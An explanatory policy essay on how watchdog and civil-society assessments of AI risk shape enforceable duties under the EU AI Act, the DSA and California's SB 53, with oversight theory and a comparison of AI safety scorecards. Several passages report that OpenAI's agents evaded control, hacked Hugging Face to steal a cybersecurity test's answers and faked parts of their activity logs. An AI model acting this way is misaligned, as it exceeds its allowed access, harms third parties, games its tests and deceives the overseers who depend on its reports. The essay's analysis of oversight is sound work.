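# How civil-society and watchdog assessments of AI systemic risk shape enforceable obligations

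## Systemic risk, outside assessors and enforceable duties

Non-governmental organisations regularly examine AI companies and publish what they find. Some grade safety practices across the industry. Others test products for harmful output, check whether companies keep their written promises, or comment on draft rules. None of them can fine a company or order it to change, so their findings gain legal force only when a legislature, regulator or court takes them up. Much of that legal activity has taken place in the European Union, which passed its Digital Services Act in 2022 and its AI Act in 2024, and in California, which passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025.

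In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken California's AI safety law, SB 53, at least three times that year. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to assign every new model a risk tier in each of four categories, but had since released models with no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. Two months later the state sued OpenAI. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the suit grew out of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's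 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. It is hard to establish whether the watchdog's allegations had anything to do with the suit.

### Three legal ideas of large-scale harm

European and Californian lawmakers have written three different tests for the kind of AI risk that justifies special duties.

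The AI Act's systemic-risk test applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it. Because high-impact capabilities are hard to measure directly, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. This presumption can apply before a model has caused any harm.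 A provider may try to rebut it, and the European Commission may designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU rulebook of July 2025 that providers can use to show that they comply, gives more detail. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, lists the Code's default systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offences, and harmful manipulation. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, and they fail to prevent or stop it.

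The Digital Services Act (DSA) also uses the phrase "systemic risk", but with a different meaning. Its Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. The article lists four groups of risk without giving a general definition: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being. It covers AI that is part of such a service, for instance a recommender system or a built-in image generator.

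California's lawmakers chose the term "catastrophic risk" and put numbers in it. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Press summaries often mention only deaths, but serious injuries count equally. All the harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

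- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from lawful federal government activity. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people and would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators lowered the threshold and dropped the audit requirement.

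| | AI Act, Article 3(65) | DSA, Article 34 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Very large platforms and search engines | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Size test | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | 45 million monthly users in the EU | More than 10²⁶ operations of training compute |
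| Minimum harm in figures | None | None | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Who enforces | European Commission, through its AI Office | European Commission | California's attorney general, in court |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation |

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law.

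The Hugging Face hack was the kind of harm SB 53 describes, an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control, but it fell far short of the law's threshold for size. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, in effect to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test the company had set them. Nobody died, and no one has put the damage near $1 billion. At a hearing in August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

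That conclusion concerns the duty to report incidents, which is narrower than the duty to plan for risks. A developer's framework must address the possibility of a catastrophe, but an incident is generally reportable only after death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm has happened. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the hack, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could use that finding to argue that reporting was mandatory, but the state read the law more narrowly.

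In the EU, the same event matches two of the Code's default risks, loss of control and cyber offence, without having to meet a casualty threshold. But OpenAI could argue that the AI Act did not yet apply, because Article 2 exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market and, by the state's account, the agents ran on experimental versions. The DSA seems not to cover the hack, because the harm came from a laboratory test rather than the service of a very large platform. By contrast, Article 34 of the DSA would clearly cover sexualised images of real people circulating on a social network, while SB 53 would not. An assessor who wants legal consequences has to know which of these legal tests the evidence can meet.

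### Who does the assessing

The meaning of "civil society" is contested. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for people and organisations that act in the public interest, specifically those that defend fundamental rights and challenge social injustice. They caution EU institutions about groups with largely corporate backing and groups that concentrate on "existential" harms and, in their view, draw attention away from harms already happening. Some of the organisations most active on SB 53, a law about catastrophes, might not qualify under that definition. A wider definition suits this subject better, because what matters for an outside assessment is that it comes from a body other than the company, its paid contractor or the state.

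Campaign groups mostly work from public documents. The Midas Project compares companies' releases with their published commitments. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition whose letter the Economic Security Project publicised, questioned whether OpenAI was meeting its legal duty to put its nonprofit mission first. Research nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research do technical research on AI models' capabilities and behaviour. Consumer and child-protection bodies have traditionally used product tests, complaints and litigation, and some go straight to court. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups that sued five leading AI companies in November 2026 to halt further development. University teams audit platforms, run experiments on models and analyse the law. They usually publish more slowly than campaigners but describe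 their methods in more detail.

Companies also hire firms to test models before release, under contracts that set what the testers may see and say. Governments run their own evaluation institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some laws also create official examiners. The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. For high-risk AI systems, a category separate from general-purpose models, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities designate "notified bodies", which must be independent of the provider whose system they assess. SB 53 has no equivalent. Large developers need only describe how they use third parties and disclose how far those parties took part in assessing a new model. The bill's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

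The line between outside assessment and company-controlled assessment is less clear when an independent body needs the company's permission to investigate. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face hack only because OpenAI let them in, on terms reported by Mission Local. The terms limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the failure. Their findings on the agents' behaviour are valuable, and no outsider could have produced them from public documents. But under the terms they could not address whether OpenAI had acted properly, which is the question closest to a legal breach.

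### How a recommendation hardens

An assessor's recommendation can go through several forms before it becomes an enforceable obligation. An obligation is enforceable if breaching it lets an authority or court impose an order, a fine or some other legal consequence.

When an outside assessment is first published, nobody can punish a company for ignoring it, though customers, investors and journalists may react. SB 53 does let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

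An authority can then turn a finding into a regulatory expectation by announcing, in guidelines or public statements, what it will look for when it judges compliance. A company that disregards an expectation breaks no rule but risks an inquiry. Expectations can also loosen a duty. After the Hugging Face hack, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. In Europe, as Gil Gasiola recounts, the Commission informally promised companies a year in which the AI Office would treat failures to follow the Code as good-faith efforts.

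The AI Act's articles are general, so it depends heavily on more detailed codes and technical standards to specify what an adequate risk assessment contains. Iwańska and colleagues saw the drafting of these documents as an opportunity for civil society, but also as a chance for industry to "slacken rules and widen loopholes". The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can act against a signatory that departs from the Code only by showing that it breached the Act itself. The signatory does, however, immediately lose an easy way of proving that it complies with the Act.

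A statute binds a company whether or not the company has agreed to it, and it also specifies who may enforce it. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so a watchdog that is certain it has found a violation can only publish its findings and write letters. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities share the work of enforcing the rules for other AI systems, but Marcelin counted only eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026, out of 27 that were due the previous August. New York and Illinois now have frontier-AI laws too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

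The last step is the enforcement decision, which penalizes a particular company for breaching a general duty. The Commission can impose a fine itself, which the company can challenge in the EU's courts. California's attorney general has to persuade a judge to impose one.

Recommendations do not always go through these stages in order, and some skip stages. SB 53 also allows stages to be skipped, because it makes a company's voluntary document binding on that company. The four risk categories in OpenAI's framework of May 2026 are the same four that the EU's Code treats as default systemic risks. OpenAI told Fortune that the framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". Californian law therefore obliges OpenAI to follow a document that contains a list from a voluntary European code. It is less certain how much of that list California can enforce, because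 SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not include harmful manipulation, one of the four categories. A developer may also weaken its obligations by weakening its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Four questions help to test whether an outside assessment led to a legal step. Did the assessment come first? Did the authority cite it? Does the legal text match the assessor's recommendation? Could something else explain the step, such as an incident, press coverage or a company's own disclosure?

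Dates can rule out a claim more easily than they can prove one. In February 2026 the Midas Project made a separate allegation, that OpenAI released a coding model without the safeguards against deceptive or rogue behaviour that its own rules required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the model did not need those safeguards. The Hugging Face hack came five months later, and Fortune (2026) soon pointed out that the same kind of safeguard was in question again. The February allegation therefore preceded the state's action, but the September one came after the investigation, which Bonta had announced in August, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

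Citations are better evidence of a watchdog's influence. The opening paragraphs of the state's complaint draw on the hack itself, on OpenAI's admission to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and on a warning from current and former employees. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited reports by Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware in an August letter to OpenAI about the same hack. The absence of a citation is harder to interpret, because a prosecutor may learn of a problem from a watchdog and then plead only the facts that the state can prove itself. When Nolan asked about the February allegation, Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

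SB 53 shows why recommendations should be compared with the enacted law, not just with earlier versions of the bill. In its findings, the legislature praised the recommendations of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the bill an attempt to codify them. The working group wrote its report for the governor, so it was not strictly an outside assessor, but the link between its report and the bill is unusually well documented. An analysis from the California Legislature credits the report for a provision in an earlier version that let the attorney general adjust which companies the law covers. In the enacted version, the Department of Technology may only recommend such changes to the legislature.

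A close match on an unusual detail, such as a number, a deadline or a distinctive phrase, is stronger evidence of influence than a shared theme. The state's complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies", which resembles the Midas Project's September allegation. But that passage is about the security and monitoring of test environments, while the watchdog's allegation was about missing risk tiers.

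Rival causes are the hardest to deal with because they tend to occur together. Within weeks of the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI had disclosed the incident, the press had covered it heavily and California legislators had held a hearing, all following the watchdog's earlier warning. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, it called for the law to go further, a change that one expert thought might also hinder its competitors. If California does tighten the statute, several parties will be able to say they asked for it. An incident can explain when legislators acted without explaining where they found the remedy, so a law's timing and content may need separate explanations.

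## Theory: why a regulator would rely on outside assessors

A supervisor who wants to know what a specialist is doing can check directly, take the specialist's word for it, or ask somebody else who knows. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, described these options for a legislature overseeing government agencies and found a drawback in each. Checking directly takes time and effort, the specialist may withhold important information, and an outsider saves the supervisor work but may slant the report to suit its own interests. A regulator supervising an AI company has much the same options. Political scientists and legal scholars have offered several explanations of why it might turn to outsiders. Three of them are especially useful here, though none was about AI.

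### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that the US Congress does supervise the agencies it creates, despite common complaints that it neglects to, but mostly through "fire alarm" oversight, which is less visible than "police patrol" oversight. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, hoping to find violations and discourage others. In fire alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

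The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* cites a scandal over veterans' hospitals as an example of a fire alarm. In 2014, news outlets and the veterans department's own inspector general reported long waits for care and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Members of Congress then investigated the agency and passed legislation.

McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* explains that legislators have selfish reasons to let others look for problems. They save time, the problems that reach them are sure to matter to some constituents, and they can claim credit for fixing them. If they did the looking, they might find problems that no voter cares about. The European Commission's AI Office and California's attorney general both save effort when someone else does the looking, but the electoral reasons apply only to the attorney general, who has to win elections.

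An alarm does not guarantee a response. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew far more about the procedures that let legislators intervene in agency decisions than about when individual legislators choose to do so. AI enforcement has the same gap, where an authority can receive a detailed allegation and never say whether it investigated.

AI is also a hard case for fire alarms because the people at risk often cannot see the problem. A veteran knows how long he has waited for an appointment, but someone who might be harmed by an AI model has no way of knowing that its developer skipped a safety test. The early signs of the Hugging Face hack, for instance, were visible only inside OpenAI. And if the harm is rare and sudden, complaints made after people get hurt come too late to prevent it. Outsiders would have to report the missing precaution beforehand, and to learn of it they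 need either published documents or an employee willing to talk.

If this account fits AI, we would expect watchdogs to catch mostly breaches visible in public documents or in products anyone can use. We would also expect authorities to act mainly after complaints or public incidents, and the attorney general to favour warnings about problems that worry voters. Evidence that regulators find most breaches through their own routine inspections would count against this account.

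### What a higher chance of detection is worth

A company deciding whether to skip a costly safety step may compare the saving with the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that a regulator working alone would catch 5% of breaches, and that a watchdog raises this to 50%. If the fine is $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's SB 53, the expected penalty rises from $50,000 to $500,000. If the fine is 3% of turnover, the percentage used in the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a fine of €300 million, and the expected penalty rises from €15 million to €150 million. The same assessment could therefore matter far more in Europe.

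A higher expected penalty changes a company's decision only if it exceeds the cost of complying. If the safety step costs $2 million, a $1 million fine will not deter a company that cares only about money, even when detection is certain. With the €300 million fine, the company already has reason to take any step that costs less than €15 million. The watchdog changes the decision for steps that cost between €15 million and €150 million. This calculation leaves out bad publicity and lost customers, which could easily matter more to a large company than a $1 million fine.

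It also assumes that every detected breach leads to a fine. Suppose instead that the regulator penalises all the breaches it finds itself but only one in ten of the extra breaches the watchdog reports. The chance of a fine is then 9.5% rather than 50%, and the larger expected penalty is €28.5 million. Most of the watchdog's deterrent effect disappears, although its work is as good as before.

### How many alarms are false

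A regulator might have good reason to ignore some reports. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, noted that those who sound fire alarms are by definition affected by the decisions they complain about, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Drawing on Lupia and McCubbins, she wrote that a source can be believable if it has taken some costly action, would suffer for lying, or has preferences known to match the listener's. An AI watchdog that has spent months testing a model, and that will need journalists and officials to believe it next time, meets the first two conditions reasonably well.

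The last is less likely. Bawn argued that interest groups usually hold more extreme views than legislators or agencies, who have to balance several groups, and that legislators know this. It seems to follow that when a group that wants to halt AI development calls a company unsafe, a regulator should pay more attention to the group's evidence than to its verdict. If the same group conceded that a company had complied, the verdict itself would be informative.

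Lupia and McCubbins showed that an overseer can sometimes learn from a source that may be lying. In their model, the overseer must accept or reject a proposal without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. It can spend resources to investigate, or it can listen to an informed party whose preferences may be hidden. It updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, which combines how likely it thought something was beforehand with how likely the signal would be if that thing were true.

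The same principle applies to a watchdog that makes honest mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI models breach a rule. A watchdog flags 80% of the breaches but also wrongly flags some of the 900 models that comply.

| | 20% of compliant models flagged | 5% of compliant models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 80 |
| False flags | 180 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 64% |
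| Breaches found by investigating 50 flagged models | About 15 | 32 |

Even the careless watchdog is useful, because a regulator that investigated 50 models at random would find only about five breaches. But more than two-thirds of the companies this watchdog accuses have done nothing wrong, and a regulator that acted on its flags without checking them would soon lose in court. Flags are also less reliable when breaches are rarer. If only 1% of models breached the rule, just 14% of the careful watchdog's flags would be correct.

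Real regulators do not know these rates. There are few frontier AI developers, and a watchdog's accuracy stays unknown when its allegations never get a ruling. Some disputes are about what a rule requires rather than about facts. Better testing would not have settled the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's coding model, because OpenAI disputed what its own safety rules required.

### Giving public-interest groups a seat

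Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite worried instead that regulators and companies might get on too well. In *Responsive regulation* (1992), they favoured a cooperative style of enforcement, in which officials try persuasion first and move up to harsher measures if it fails. This requires trust, but as they had argued in an earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), the conditions that foster cooperation often also foster corruption and capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Governments can make capture harder by rotating staff, limiting officials' discretion or giving one agency several industries to supervise, but these measures also hinder cooperation.

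Their solution, which they called tripartism, was to bring in a public-interest group as a third participant. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. An official tempted to go easy on a company would know that the group was well informed and could take the company to court without the regulator. Other groups should be able to compete for the group's place, to stop it from being captured too. Braithwaite later wrote, in an online summary also titled *Responsive regulation*, that without third parties, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

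Tripartism deals with the problem of hidden evidence more directly than fire alarms do, since the group sees the regulator's files and can object to a missing precaution before anyone is hurt. But those files might contain trade secrets or instructions for building a weapon, so the group would probably have to agree to confidentiality and could then no longer publish everything it found. The choice of group would also matter, because an organisation worried about catastrophes would press for very different things from one that defends fundamental rights.

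Neither California nor the EU has given outside groups this full set of powers over AI developers. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, groups should have more influence where they can get information and take part in negotiations than where they can only send letters. Enforcement out of public view should also tend to become lenient. If groups with no formal role win as much as groups with one, tripartism is less necessary than Ayres and Braithwaite thought.

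### Outsiders as intermediaries

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to the usual model of a rule-maker and a company, so that regulation runs from the regulator through an intermediary to the target. An intermediary is anyone who acts in conjunction with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does, such as an accounting firm, a certifier or a campaign group. Regulators use intermediaries for their expertise, their independence, their standing with the public, or practical abilities such as getting access to a company.

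The arrangement can be informal. A regulator that cannot monitor compliance may adopt a rule knowing that non-governmental organisations will do the monitoring, or require companies to disclose information that activists can then use against them. SB 53's requirement that large developers publish their safety frameworks can work this way, whether or not legislators planned it. Intermediaries also tell regulators where a rule is ambiguous or hard to apply, and regulators may then rewrite it. This lets outsiders influence what a duty requires, whereas the fire-alarm account is mainly about who notices a breach.

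Abbott and his co-authors describe how intermediaries fail. Accredited private auditors certified a Karachi factory shortly before a disastrous fire there in 2012. If the target pays for the inspection, it can shop around for a lenient inspector. Inspection firms also lobby regulators for rules they can check from documents, because desk work is cheaper than visits. A companion article, *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), stresses that it matters how intermediaries are selected, and by whom.

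For AI, the weak point is access, which OpenAI controlled when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face hack. Skilled intermediaries can at least test a model for dangerous abilities before release, so this account suits rare and sudden harms better than one that depends on victims complaining. The preference for paperwork could also be a problem for AI, because a watchdog without access can check whether a company has published a policy much more easily than whether its engineers follow it. Regulators who rely on watchdogs may therefore end up imposing duties to publish documents.

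If this account is right, outside assessments should have the most influence where a rule is vague and the authority is short of staff or technical knowledge. They should appear in guidelines and codes more often than in fines, and organisations with technical expertise should have more influence than those that mainly campaign. A well-staffed authority that relied just as heavily on outside assessments, or one short of expertise that ignored them, would be evidence against this account.

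### Whose complaints set the agenda

An authority that waits for complaints tends to work on whatever the complainants care about. McCubbins acknowledged that legislators suffer no political harm when scattered, unorganised people fail to take part in an agency's proceedings, because such people are unlikely to influence elections. Procedures can add to this bias. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission originally had to contract with outsiders to write its safety rules but could not cover their costs, so the job went to groups willing to pay for it themselves.

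AI watchdogs choose their targets according to their missions and funding. A group with money to study catastrophic risk will watch the leading laboratories, while a child-protection charity will test chatbots that children use. Well-known companies also attract more press coverage, which gives watchdogs a reason to focus on them. A smaller developer, or a harm to people whom no organisation represents, may get no attention, and a regulator could mistake the absence of reports for compliance.

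Companies are organised interests too, and they can complain that a regulator is too strict. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, showed that when complaints are the main check on officials, officials may give in to unjustified demands to avoid complaints. He was writing about consumers, but an AI company has more means to complain than most consumers do. Tripartism is open to a similar criticism. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argued that Ayres and Braithwaite had underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that giving such groups regulatory powers was unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

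Defenders of complaint-driven oversight can reply that patrols are selective too, since somebody has to choose the sample and an agency with few staff will not patrol much. Governments can also reduce the bias, for example by paying for under-represented groups to take part, which McCubbins listed among the tools available to politicians. The weakest reply is that rival groups correct each other because a regulator usually hears from both the winners and the losers. It does not answer the objection that some of the losers are not organised enough to be heard.

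A regulator can both listen to outsiders and investigate for itself, as Lupia and McCubbins's model allows. A small number of random inspections would show what the outsiders are missing. In the false-alarm illustration, the careless watchdog leaves 740 models unflagged, and 20 of them (2.7%) are in breach. If a regulator inspected some unflagged models at random and found breaches in 10% of them, it would know that the watchdogs were examining the wrong models.

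## Scorecards that grade AI companies

A regulator that relies on complaints learns little about companies nobody is watching. Scorecards partly fill this gap because the assessor asks every company on a list the same questions. Journalists can easily report the resulting letter grade or number, but it is hard to use in court because a low grade is not in itself a violation of any law.

### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

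The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how responsibly they develop and release advanced AI. The institute is a nonprofit that also campaigns for AI regulation. It published the first edition in November 2024 and the fourth, which covers nine companies, in July 2026.

Its staff chose the companies partly from a public leaderboard of model capability, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Until 3 June, they gathered evidence from company policies, technical reports, research papers, news investigations and benchmark results. To fill gaps in the public record, they also emailed each company 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, the use of new models inside the company, and outside testing, including whether the testers had financial or governance ties to the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the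 Chinese company Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not.

The staff sorted this material into 37 indicators across six domains, which range from current harms to plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Each indicator is a topic with a collection of facts about each company, not a pass-fail test. One covers whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before its release.

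Seven outside experts in AI research and governance read the evidence for the domains in their field and gave each company one letter grade per domain. They graded against absolute standards, so all nine companies could have failed. The institute let each reviewer decide how to weight the indicators within a domain. On its scale, an A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

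Because the domains count equally, an indicator counts for more when its domain has fewer indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four on existential safety would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing would make up less than 2%.

### Why Anthropic's grades do not average to its score

Anthropic came first overall with a C+. Its grades convert to points as follows.

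| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The points total 15.3, for an average of 2.55, but the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary lists Anthropic's overall score as 2.66.

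The likely explanation is rounding. Suppose three reviewers gave a company a B, a B- and a B- in one domain. Its domain score would be 2.8, but the printed letter would be a B-, worth 2.7, while the overall score would still use the 2.8. To produce Anthropic's gap, rounding would need to remove an average of only about a tenth of a point per domain, and neighbouring letters are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. All nine companies have published scores higher than the average of their printed letters, which fits always rounding down. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

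Rounding down also lowers some of the headline grades. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic (2.66) a B- instead of a C+ and OpenAI (2.28) a C+ instead of a C. xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) would have received a D- instead of an F, leaving Mistral (0.33) as the only company to fail. Rounding down is a defensible convention, but the numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades.

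### What the reviewers found

Google DeepMind came third with 2.01, a C. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry. Six companies failed it, and none did better than a D+. Mistral came last overall, although it is based in the EU, which has gone further than most in regulating AI.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each company may relax its standards whenever a rival does,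 one careless developer could lead all of them to relax theirs.

Other findings concern practices that a regulator might want to examine. No company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models that the institute selected. These controlled experiments measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An enforcement lawyer would probably find this fact about the order of events more useful than OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment.

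### Two other ways to score a company

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, for example as a number of deaths. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for exemplary treatment, and definite commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

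Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers chose an ambitious benchmark, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion. A company cannot easily dismiss those provisions as impractical when a competitor has already adopted them.

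SaferAI's ranking differs slightly from the Index's. SaferAI scored Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on threat modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. The Index also gives credit for other things, such as published safety research, and puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The two assessments are not fully independent, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though the Index's own reviewers do the grading.

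The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets one point for disclosing how much energy it used to build a model, regardless of the amount. It can also get the point by explaining that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

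IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average has gone up and down:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six |

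The editions are not directly comparable, so the rise and later fall in scores does not by itself show that companies became more open and then more secretive. In 2024, companies could earn points by publishing new information in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025, the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. For instance, they no longer accepted "text generation" as a useful description of what a language model can do. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The average fell by 17 points, so stricter questions alone are unlikely to explain Meta's drop.

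SaferAI has also changed its method. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduced SaferAI's first rating system, which scored companies out of five based on all their public documents rather than only their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep the current criteria fixed, which would make it easier to see whether a company's commitments are getting weaker.

| | AI Safety Index (2026) | SaferAI ratings (2025) | Transparency Index (2025) |
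|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Safety practices in general | Written safety commitments | Public disclosure |
| Who scores | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's own researchers | The index's research team |
| Weights | Each reviewer decides | Fixed in advance | One point per indicator |
| Published reasons | Evidence and selected comments | Quotations and reasoning for every score | Company reports with scores |
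| Top | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 out of 100 |
| Bottom | Mistral, 0.33 | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

### A verdict without indicators

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, published that month by The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

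One of the signatories was Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, whose Index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. His signature is consistent with that ranking because the Index graded companies against absolute standards, so the top company could still score poorly. Anthropic received a C+, with a D+ for existential safety.

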